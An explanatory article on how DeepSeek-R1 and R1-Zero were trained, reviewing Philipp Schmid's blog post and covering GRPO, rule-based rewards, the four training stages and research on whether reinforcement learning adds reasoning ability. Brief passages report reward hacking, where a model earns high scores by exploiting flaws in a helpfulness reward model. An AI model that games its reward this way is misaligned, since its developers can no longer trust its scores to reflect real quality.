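# Philipp Schmid's explainers on how DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning models were trained

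## What Schmid's posts cover and the terms they assume

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that before it answers, it writes out a long stretch of working in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. Philipp Schmid, an engineer who writes about open models for software developers, summarised how DeepSeek made it in *Bite: How Deepseek R1 was trained* (2025) (the Bite). The post takes only about four minutes to read because it uses terms like "policy", "SFT" and "pass@1" without defining them and assumes that the reader knows why R1 mattered.

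### Why people wanted an account of R1

The American company OpenAI had announced its model o1 about four months earlier. Slides from a May 2025 talk, which the Swiss open-source association CH Open (2025) published, present o1 as the first large reasoning model and explain the problem it addressed. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, uses a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or a piece of a word), however hard the question is. If a model answers only "Yes" to "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?", then an open problem, it has used no more computation than it would on an easy sum. Letting the model write many more tokens before it answers gives it more computation. Computation used while a model is answering, rather than during training, is usually called test-time compute.

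OpenAI had shown that longer reasoning helps, but it had not published how to train a model to benefit from reasoning at length. That is the hard part, since a model can easily fill pages with useless working. One of the CH Open slides has the question "how did it actually work?" about o1, and the next subject in the talk is R1.

DeepSeek released two things that OpenAI had kept back: R1's weights and a paper on the method, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Sean Goedecke, an engineer at GitHub, wrote in *What did DeepSeek figure out about reasoning with DeepSeek-R1?* that DeepSeek, unlike the big Western labs, had explained what it did. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, published the day after the release, Nathan Lambert, who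 writes the newsletter Interconnects, called R1 a true replication of o1.

The name "R1" was slightly ambiguous because the release included eight models, according to AINews (2025), a daily digest of online AI discussion. Two were full-size, with 671 billion parameters (another word for weights): R1 itself and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The other six were smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on material produced with R1, a procedure called distillation. The licence allowed commercial use and further distillation. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which partly explains the excitement.

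AINews also recorded Reddit users who doubted that "open source" was the right label because they could not find the training code and datasets. Outsiders could run R1 and read a description of how DeepSeek trained it, but they could not use the Bite to repeat the training exactly.

### Schmid and the posts

When R1 came out, Schmid was a technical lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains much of the software people use to run them. On the blog's about page, Schmid describes leading the company's partnerships with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and creating Inference Endpoints, a Hugging Face product for deploying models. In a 2024 GitHub profile, Schmid lists the same job title and says the work includes "evangelism and advocacy" through posts on LinkedIn and X.

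AINews' *TinyZero* (2025), the digest's issue for 23 and 24 January, includes Schmid's announcement about leaving Hugging Face. In a later GitHub profile, Schmid reports joining Google DeepMind in 2025 and describes a mission of helping "every developer" to build with AI. Schmid also describes the blog there as a place to break down complex AI concepts and share practical tutorials. Google Cloud's speaker page, *Philipp Schmid*, and AI Engineer's 2026 conference biography, also titled *Philipp Schmid*, both list Schmid's current title as Staff Engineer at Google DeepMind.

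So the readers are developers who want to know what a new model is and whether they can use it. Most will never train one of this size. The short headed sections, numbered steps and bullet points suit them. Schmid kept this style after moving to Google. A March 2025 post on Hugging Face's *Philipp Schmid* profile page announces Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as "our best Gemini model" in a bulleted summary with emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and competes with R1. The Bite predates the move, but anything Schmid wrote about reasoning models from that spring on comes from an employee of a company that sells one.

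The Bite has four parts. It opens with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used, which it explains in four steps and then contrasts with the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). An "exhibit" on R1-Zero follows. After that come the four stages that led from the base model to R1, in which fine-tuning on examples alternates with reinforcement learning. The post closes with three points under the heading "Surprises":

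- DeepSeek used neither Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many branching continuations much as game-playing programs do, nor process reward models, which are networks that score each step of the reasoning.
- Fine-tuning the model before applying GRPO can make the training faster and more stable.
- Simple rule-based rewards for accuracy and format work better than complex reward models.

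Distillation does not come up. That omission matters for these readers because the six distilled models were the only ones most developers could hope to run on their own machines. Reddit users estimated that the full R1 needed around 700 gigabytes of memory, according to AINews's summary that week.

Schmid's site dates the Bite 17 January 2025, which is probably a few days too early. The post relies on results that DeepSeek published with R1, and both AINews and Interconnects put the model's release on 20 January.

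Schmid also posted about R1 on X, but only traces of those threads have been found. The AINews issue on the release mentions three: one compared R1's score on a mathematics test with o1's (79.8% against 79.2%), one described a "five-stage" training pipeline, and one discussed how reinforcement learning improved reasoning without complex reward models. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote that part of the digest, so its wording is weak evidence of what Schmid wrote. The five stages probably don't contradict the Bite's four, since AINews's own list reaches five by counting the training of R1-Zero as a step. No LinkedIn thread on R1 from January to March 2025 has been found, nor has a second post with the "Bite" label. The one longer companion piece is *Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial from 31 January in which Schmid reproduces part of the training on a small scale.

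### The vocabulary

Most of the terms the Bite assumes concern what happens to a model at different points in its training. One question will do to illustrate them: what is 17 × 24? (It is 408.)

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base. Given the question, it continues with whatever text its training makes likely. That could be "408", a wrong number, or "What is 18 × 24?", since the question might come from a worksheet, where the next line would be another question.

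A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its final answer. For 17 × 24, it might be "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408". The model reads each intermediate result when it produces the next token, so it can split a multiplication that it might get wrong in one go into pieces that it gets right. Researchers had known for some years that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" gets many models to do this. DeepSeek aimed to train R1 to do it much more consistently, with longer working in which the model questions its own steps more.

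Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is further training on example answers. Someone supplies the question and a written solution, such as the three-step one above, and the training adjusts the weights to make each token of that solution more probable given the tokens before it. The model learns to reproduce the example's method and style. Doubling 17 and halving 24 also gives the right answer, since 34 × 12 is 408, but the training gives that method no credit because it isn't in the example.

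Some researchers see this as a serious weakness. Nouha Dziri argues in *DeepSeek R1* that SFT forces a model towards the "right" response without letting it discover the reasoning for itself, and compares R1-Zero to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned from self-play alone. DeepSeek started from a similar hypothesis, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero but still used it twice in making R1.

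Reinforcement learning, or RL, needs no worked solution. The model writes several attempts at each question. Suppose it writes four, of which two end in 408, one in 398 and one in 418. A program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, which is 1 if the final number matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the two incorrect ones less likely, and repeats this over many questions. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. In the Bite, "policy" means the model being trained this way.

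With a reward like this, the 34 × 12 route scores as much as the usual one, so the model can find methods that nobody showed it. But an attempt that gets two steps wrong and reaches 408 by luck also receives full marks. If all four attempts had failed, there would have been no success to reinforce. RL builds on things the model already gets right sometimes, so the quality of the base model matters a great deal.

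A rule-based reward is a score computed by a fixed procedure, such as checking the final number in a mathematics answer or running a program against a set of tests. No such simple check works for a request like "write a kind letter to my landlord", so developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score the answers. Schmid blurs this difference in the Bite by using the phrase "rule-based reward models" for the scoring of mathematics and code, where DeepSeek deliberately used no neural reward model. Newcomers can read the phrase as "rule-based rewards".

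The last two terms, AIME and pass@1, concern measurement. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for US high-school students, and AI developers used the 2024 problems to test reasoning models. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that are correct. A model that solves a problem in 4 attempts out of 16 scores 25% on that problem, and the overall figure is the average across problems. The 2024 competition had only 30 problems in its two papers, so one lucky guess in a single run raises the score by more than three points. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this effect. The R1 and o1 scores that Schmid compared on X are now only of historical interest, but the 0.6-point gap between them is less than a fifth of one problem. That supports the Bite's claim that R1 "rivals" o1,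 but wouldn't support a claim that it was better.

### Two versions of DeepSeek's paper

Schmid could read only the first version of DeepSeek's paper, posted in January 2025. Later that year, *Nature* published an article by the same team, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. DeepSeek then replaced the January text online with a much longer one that closely follows the *Nature* article. The longer text and the *Nature* supplement both include background on DeepSeek-V3 and a comparison of GRPO with PPO. The online paper kept its title, so a link in an old blog post now leads to a different text from the one the blogger read.

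The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains much that a practitioner would have wanted in January. Early readers learned from the paper that reasoning behaviour emerged after "thousands of RL steps", a phrase AINews quoted on the day of release. The revised version gives 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, with 32 questions per step, and lists the learning rate and other settings. It also has supplementary sections on the cost of training, the loss in performance from making the model stick to one language, and a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

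Some of the numbers also changed. In the Bite, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while in the revised paper it rises to 77.9%. Mismatches like this are not Schmid's fault. It is only fair to call something in the post a mistake if it conflicts with what DeepSeek had made public by January 2025.

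## Training by reinforcement learning alone: GRPO and R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base for 10,400 steps. It used the same algorithm and much the same rewards to train R1, so a practitioner would start with R1-Zero.

### How GRPO updates a model

The four steps in Schmid's account of GRPO are to sample several answers to a question, score them, compute each answer's advantage, and update the model. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. Scoring gives every answer $o_i$ a reward $r_i$, and the advantage $A_i$ compares that reward with the rest of the group:

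$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, which was 16 for R1-Zero. The standard deviation, std, measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the 16 answers were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so training reinforces a right answer much more strongly when right answers are rare.

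If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards for that question.

The fourth step adjusts the weights to raise the following quantity, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives in a slightly longer notation:

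$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i|q)} \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i|q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i|q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)} - 1$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $q$ for a question, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over questions and their groups of answers.
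- $\pi_\theta(o_i|q)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights, writes answer $o_i$ to question $q$. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability for the slightly older copy that actually wrote the answers.
- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the two. At 1.1, the answer has become 10% more probable since the model wrote it.
- "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit.
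- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ belongs to a third copy, the reference model. $D_i$ estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from that reference, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift counts.

Clipping stops a single batch of answers from changing the model too much. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a common setting, the formula stops pushing a right answer's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its earlier value, and stops pushing a wrong answer's probability down once it falls to 0.8 times. If an update makes a right answer *less* probable, the "min" selects the unclipped term, so the formula still pushes the probability back up. DeepSeek may have used a wider range than 0.2, since the credits in the revised version name a researcher who proposed "a large PPO clipping strategy" to improve GRPO.

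Sampling is slow, so DeepSeek sampled answers in bulk. Two copies of the model are necessary because the model changes while training on those answers. In a parallel run on a smaller Qwen model, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since generating the answers.

### GRPO or PPO

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. Schmid lists three differences between the two algorithms. All three match the revised version, which also includes some reasons that the Bite leaves out.

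PPO needs a second network, called the value model, to estimate the expected reward from each point in an unfinished answer. GRPO doesn't use one. Schmid mentions that this saves memory, and the saving is large because the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek also left it out because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from the first part of an answer.

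GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline instead. According to Schmid, this suits reward models, which developers often train by comparing several outputs for one input. That may be so, but R1-Zero had no neural reward model, so the saved computation is a better argument for using GRPO in this run.

The third difference concerns the KL term. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, while GRPO puts the term directly in the objective. The Bite doesn't explain why this matters. *DeepSeek-R1* says that penalties at every token add up, so PPO may discourage the long answers DeepSeek wanted. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version from time to time, because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

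None of this shows that GRPO produces a better model than PPO. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, using its own 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the parameter λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0. This parameter controls how much PPO relies on the value model's estimates rather than on the final reward. At 1.0 the direct weight of the final reward is the same for every token, while at 0.95 it shrinks by 5% per token counting back from the end, so it is below 1% for a token 100 places before the end.

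That was one small model and one type of problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and also found only small differences. On problems like those in the training set, GRPO came last on their measure of efficiency, but only 1.3 points behind the best. The case for GRPO is that it costs less to run and has less to tune.

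### The rewards and the questions

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero two rewards and added them with equal weight. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The format reward depends on whether the model put its reasoning between a pair of markers. Because the rewards are added, the model can still learn to use the markers from a group of 16 wrong answers, if some of those answers used them and others didn't.

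Schmid describes the accuracy check for programming problems as "compiled LeetCode problem" (LeetCode is a website of coding exercises). DeepSeek ran the programs against test cases, which is a stricter check than compiling, since a program can compile and still give wrong results.

In the first version of its paper, DeepSeek said it used fixed rules because a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in a long run, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the procedure. These are good reasons to avoid such a model, and DeepSeek later documented a case of hacking with a reward model for helpfulness. But they aren't a direct comparison on reasoning problems, so they don't support Schmid's claim that fixed rules are "more effective" than complex reward models. It would have been more accurate to say that fixed rules are safer and require less computation.

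The Bite goes further wrong on the training data. Schmid writes that DeepSeek applied GRPO to "unsupervised reasoning text completions", which sounds as if the model continued arbitrary passages of text. It was probably a compression of the phrase "without any supervised data" in the first version, where DeepSeek meant that it supplied no worked solutions. It did supply a way to check every answer. The revised version describes the reasoning questions:

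| Type | Questions | How a program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Matches a number, expression or equation to the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Runs the code on hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option with the correct one |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares an option or number with the correct one |

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. When it does, the training reinforces the reasoning that led to the guess. Repeating the method in another field takes questions whose answers are easy to check and hard to guess, which is a much stricter requirement than having a lot of text.

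### What changed during the run

R1-Zero's final score on AIME 2024 is 71.0% in the first version of the paper and 77.9% in the revised one. Both scores probably come from the same model, because R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and two programming benchmarks are identical in both versions. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the 71.0% score to 86.7%.

Schmid calls R1-Zero's score of 71.0% comparable to the 74.4% of an early version of o1. The comparison is fair for mathematics, but R1-Zero was well behind in programming, scoring 50.0% against 63.4% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems.

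Accuracy improved most on the harder problems. On a dataset of mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early on and stayed there. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, which excludes the much larger cost of training the base model.

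Answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found 5 to 7 times as many of them at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

The best-known example is the "aha moment", which the Bite doesn't mention. While solving an algebra problem, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek presented this as a demonstration of the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning, since it had neither prompted the model to reflect nor specifically rewarded it for doing so.

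Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether this self-reflection was new. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but when they sampled 100 answers per question, those with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without in nearly half the cases.

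They also found that R1-Zero's correct answers to these problems were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per answer, the 5- to 7-fold increase it reported may be due entirely to longer answers.

R1-Zero had obvious faults too. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which DeepSeek attributes to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English. It was also worse than its base model at following instructions, scoring 46.6% against 58.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit requirements such as a length limit. The two rewards covered only correct answers and the required format, not obeying a user's other instructions.

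### Length, difficulty and later corrections to GRPO

Schmid takes the longer answers as a sign that the model "naturally learns" to use more thinking time, but some of the added length may have come from a flaw in the algorithm. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed adds up a term for each token and divides the total by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right.

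Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. On a small Qwen model, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening the answers even after the rewards had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy.

It isn't clear how much this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole answer and doesn't divide by length. But formulas are weak evidence about code, because Liu and colleagues found that five open-source implementations of PPO divide by length even though PPO's formula doesn't.

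Removing the division can also make answers grow too long. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, repeated the R1-Zero approach with a trillion-parameter model. At first they left the division out to get longer answers, since long right answers then count for more in the update. When the answers later grew out of control, they put it back. The two groups therefore blame opposite choices for the same problem. Both can be right, because keeping the division favors length in wrong answers, while removing it favors length in right ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the model succeeds.

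Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO removes that weighting, but *DisCO* (2025) shows that another remains. If a share p of the answers is right, the total push towards them is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.06 for one it gets right once in 16 attempts, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. With the original division, the ratio is only about 2 to 1. Dr. GRPO therefore shifts weight away from hard questions, which may be the most useful ones for training a reasoning model.

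Researchers have found less reason to keep the KL term. It was originally used to keep a model close to the kind of text on which its reward model was accurate, but Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed check is not limited to one kind of text. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left accuracy on single attempts about the same but greatly reduced the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Tang and colleagues kept the term for their first stage and then dropped it.

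### Does the training create reasoning or draw it out?

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could have two explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have learned to solve reliably what it could already solve sometimes. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek leaned towards the first explanation and described a model that "autonomously develops" problem-solving strategies. In the revised version, it attributes more of the improvement to the base model. It says the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces, so the base model can produce plausible solutions and reinforcement learning selects the good ones. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

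DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the answers got longer, the models started repeating themselves. The method worked only once DeepSeek moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that it depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also reports success with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. This is DeepSeek's best evidence that the training does more than bring out imitations of o1. But Qwen2-Math-7B was specialised in mathematics, and a model's pretraining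 data seems to matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. When they first gave the model extra pretraining on mathematical text and solved problems, the same method raised its average to 20.7%.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested this under controlled conditions. With the same amount of computation, an intermediate stage of training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data.

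Yue and colleagues made the strongest case that the training adds no new ability. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. As training went on, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By this account, reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but loses some rare ones.

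The base model could have reached some correct answers by guessing. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. Among the hardest AIME problems it solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore doesn't explain away the result, although six problems is a very small sample. A bigger limitation is that their main experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero.

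Researchers still disagreed about this in 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the pattern, arguing that without outside help the model trains only on answers it has sampled itself, so training can exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model contains, but not add to it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It follows individual problems through training and reports that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining on problems the model already solves. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256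 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they used.

Tang and colleagues found both effects in sequence in *Ring-Zero*, the closest of these studies to R1-Zero in scale. In an early "discovery" phase, the number of problems their model could solve in 1,024 attempts rose. That number then levelled off, and in a longer "sharpening" phase the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. If R1-Zero's training followed the same pattern, DeepSeek's first account and its critics' account would each describe part of the run.

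Researchers can disagree about whether the same measurements show a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school arithmetic problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. By the test that Yue and colleagues used, the gain in pass@256 is a small expansion of what the model can do. Bangera and Gupta read it as sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems at the start and its internal signals of a reasoning mistake got no clearer during training. But with pass@256 already at 94.5% before training, the benchmark left very little room to detect anything other than sharpening.

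## The four stages from base model to DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero could solve hard mathematics problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and it often ignored instructions. DeepSeek wanted R1 to have the same mathematical ability without these faults. Schmid divides the work into four stages: fine-tuning on a small set of examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning on a much larger set of examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also covers general requests.

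DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base for the second round of fine-tuning, stage 3. The model from stage 2 generated most of the examples for that stage, and R1-Zero's answers had earlier become examples for stage 1, but R1 inherited weights from neither model. The Bite leaves out the restart, so a reader would naturally assume that a single model goes through all four stages. Schmid could have included it, since the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* already mentioned it.

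The revised version gives scores for R1-Zero and for the model at the end of each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

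Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives competitors chess-style ratings. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares the tested model's answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length. The differences between the rows are still the best evidence of what each stage did, though later models have long since surpassed these scores.

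### Stage 1: fine-tuning on cold-start data

Reinforcement learning on a base model can be unstable at first. To avoid this "cold start phase", as DeepSeek called it, the company first fine-tuned R1's base model on a few thousand long reasoning examples, which it named "cold-start data". The term is confusing because *Understanding Reasoning LLMs* (Raschka, 2025) applies "cold start" to the training of R1-Zero, which had no prior fine-tuning and therefore no cold-start data.

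To make the examples, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers, using automatic rules to discard those that repeated themselves or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, then tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question where necessary. It also wrote a clean solution for each, because R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer. Human annotators set the style by rewriting some of the reasoning. A language model imitated their versions, and people checked the results.

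DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases. DeepSeek removed any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

Schmid says the data came from "fine-tuned models, R1-zero and human annotator", which is about right. Schmid also says the examples were "up to 10k token-long", which has no apparent source in DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek says only that there were "thousands" of examples, so Schmid may have mistaken the number of examples for their length. Examples of 10,000 tokens would not be surprising, though, since those in stage 3 average 5,355 tokens and the software accepted up to 32,768.

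In the revised version, DeepSeek calls the motive for this stage "primarily product-driven". Users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking, so the annotators wrote in the first person. R1 tends to write "I", while R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek admits that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says that it mostly reflects its engineers' choices. A phrase like "Hmm, let me check that" from R1 is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

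This stage fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples, which raised its AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0% and its IF-Eval score from 58.6% to 71.7%. The large AIME gain from so few examples fits the view that the base model already had much of the reasoning ability. DeepSeek describes the AIME score as a partial loss of reasoning ability compared with R1-Zero's 77.9% and blames the small dataset, but the fine-tuning did not start from R1-Zero.

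### Does fine-tuning first make the training faster and more stable?

Schmid lists this among the Bite's "surprises". In January, DeepSeek gave stability as its reason for the stage. It only asked whether a small amount of good data could also speed up training, and it has not published a comparison of the same run with and without cold-start data. R1's training took about 80 hours on 512 chips, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero on the same chips. But R1 started from examples that R1-Zero had generated, so its training also depended on those 198 hours.

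Other researchers have made the comparison on smaller models. In *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025), a study of product recommendation, the model that skipped fine-tuning earned lower and more erratic rewards, improved more slowly and never caught up. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models that search the web and use tools, reports that about half of the projects it covers skip the cold start for simplicity. Those that use one report steadier early training and faster progress. One of them found it essential for complex web tasks, where an untrained model almost never succeeds. GRPO's formula gives reason to expect this, since the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

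The benefit of fine-tuning first depends on how hard the problems are. *G1* (2025) tested 7-billion-parameter models on problems about graphs, which are networks of points and links. On the easy problems, the model without prior fine-tuning scored slightly higher, 96.9% against 95.1%. On the hardest, prior fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.7% to 23.6%.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also do harm. For *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on ordinary solutions, without the long reasoning of R1's examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning held back useful reasoning habits. After 500 fine-tuning steps, the model later became much less likely to check its work or go through cases one by one. The type of example can't be the whole reason, because the examples in *G1* also came from an ordinary chat model and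 they helped. The amount of fine-tuning seems to matter too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites work in which early fine-tuning checkpoints were better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones.

DeepSeek's initial fine-tuning was small. For example, three passes through 5,000 examples, at 128 examples per step, would take fewer than 120 steps. Schmid says that fine-tuning first "can" make training faster and more stable, and that qualified claim has held up well.

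### Stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

Stage 2 repeats R1-Zero's training from the better starting point, with the same kinds of question and the same fixed checks. The only new element is a language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek adds to the accuracy reward. It is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the question is in English and 900 of the 1,000 words in the reasoning are English, the reward is 0.9.

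DeepSeek tested the new reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. The reward kept language consistency stable and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. It did not publish the same test on the full-size model, so the reward's effect on R1's own scores is unknown.

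The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain how such a mild preference could do harm. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, but 8 are entirely in English and 8 are only 90% in English. Their accuracy rewards are equal, so only the language reward differs. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if 8 answers were right and 8 wrong. So on questions the model has mastered, training pushes as hard for a small difference in language as it would for correctness on other questions.

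Most of the gains from this stage were in reasoning. The AIME score rose by 15 points and the Codeforces rating by 153, while the IF-Eval score barely changed. On ArenaHard, another test of answers to general requests, the score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. This is unsurprising, since no reward in this stage depended on whether a user would like the answer.

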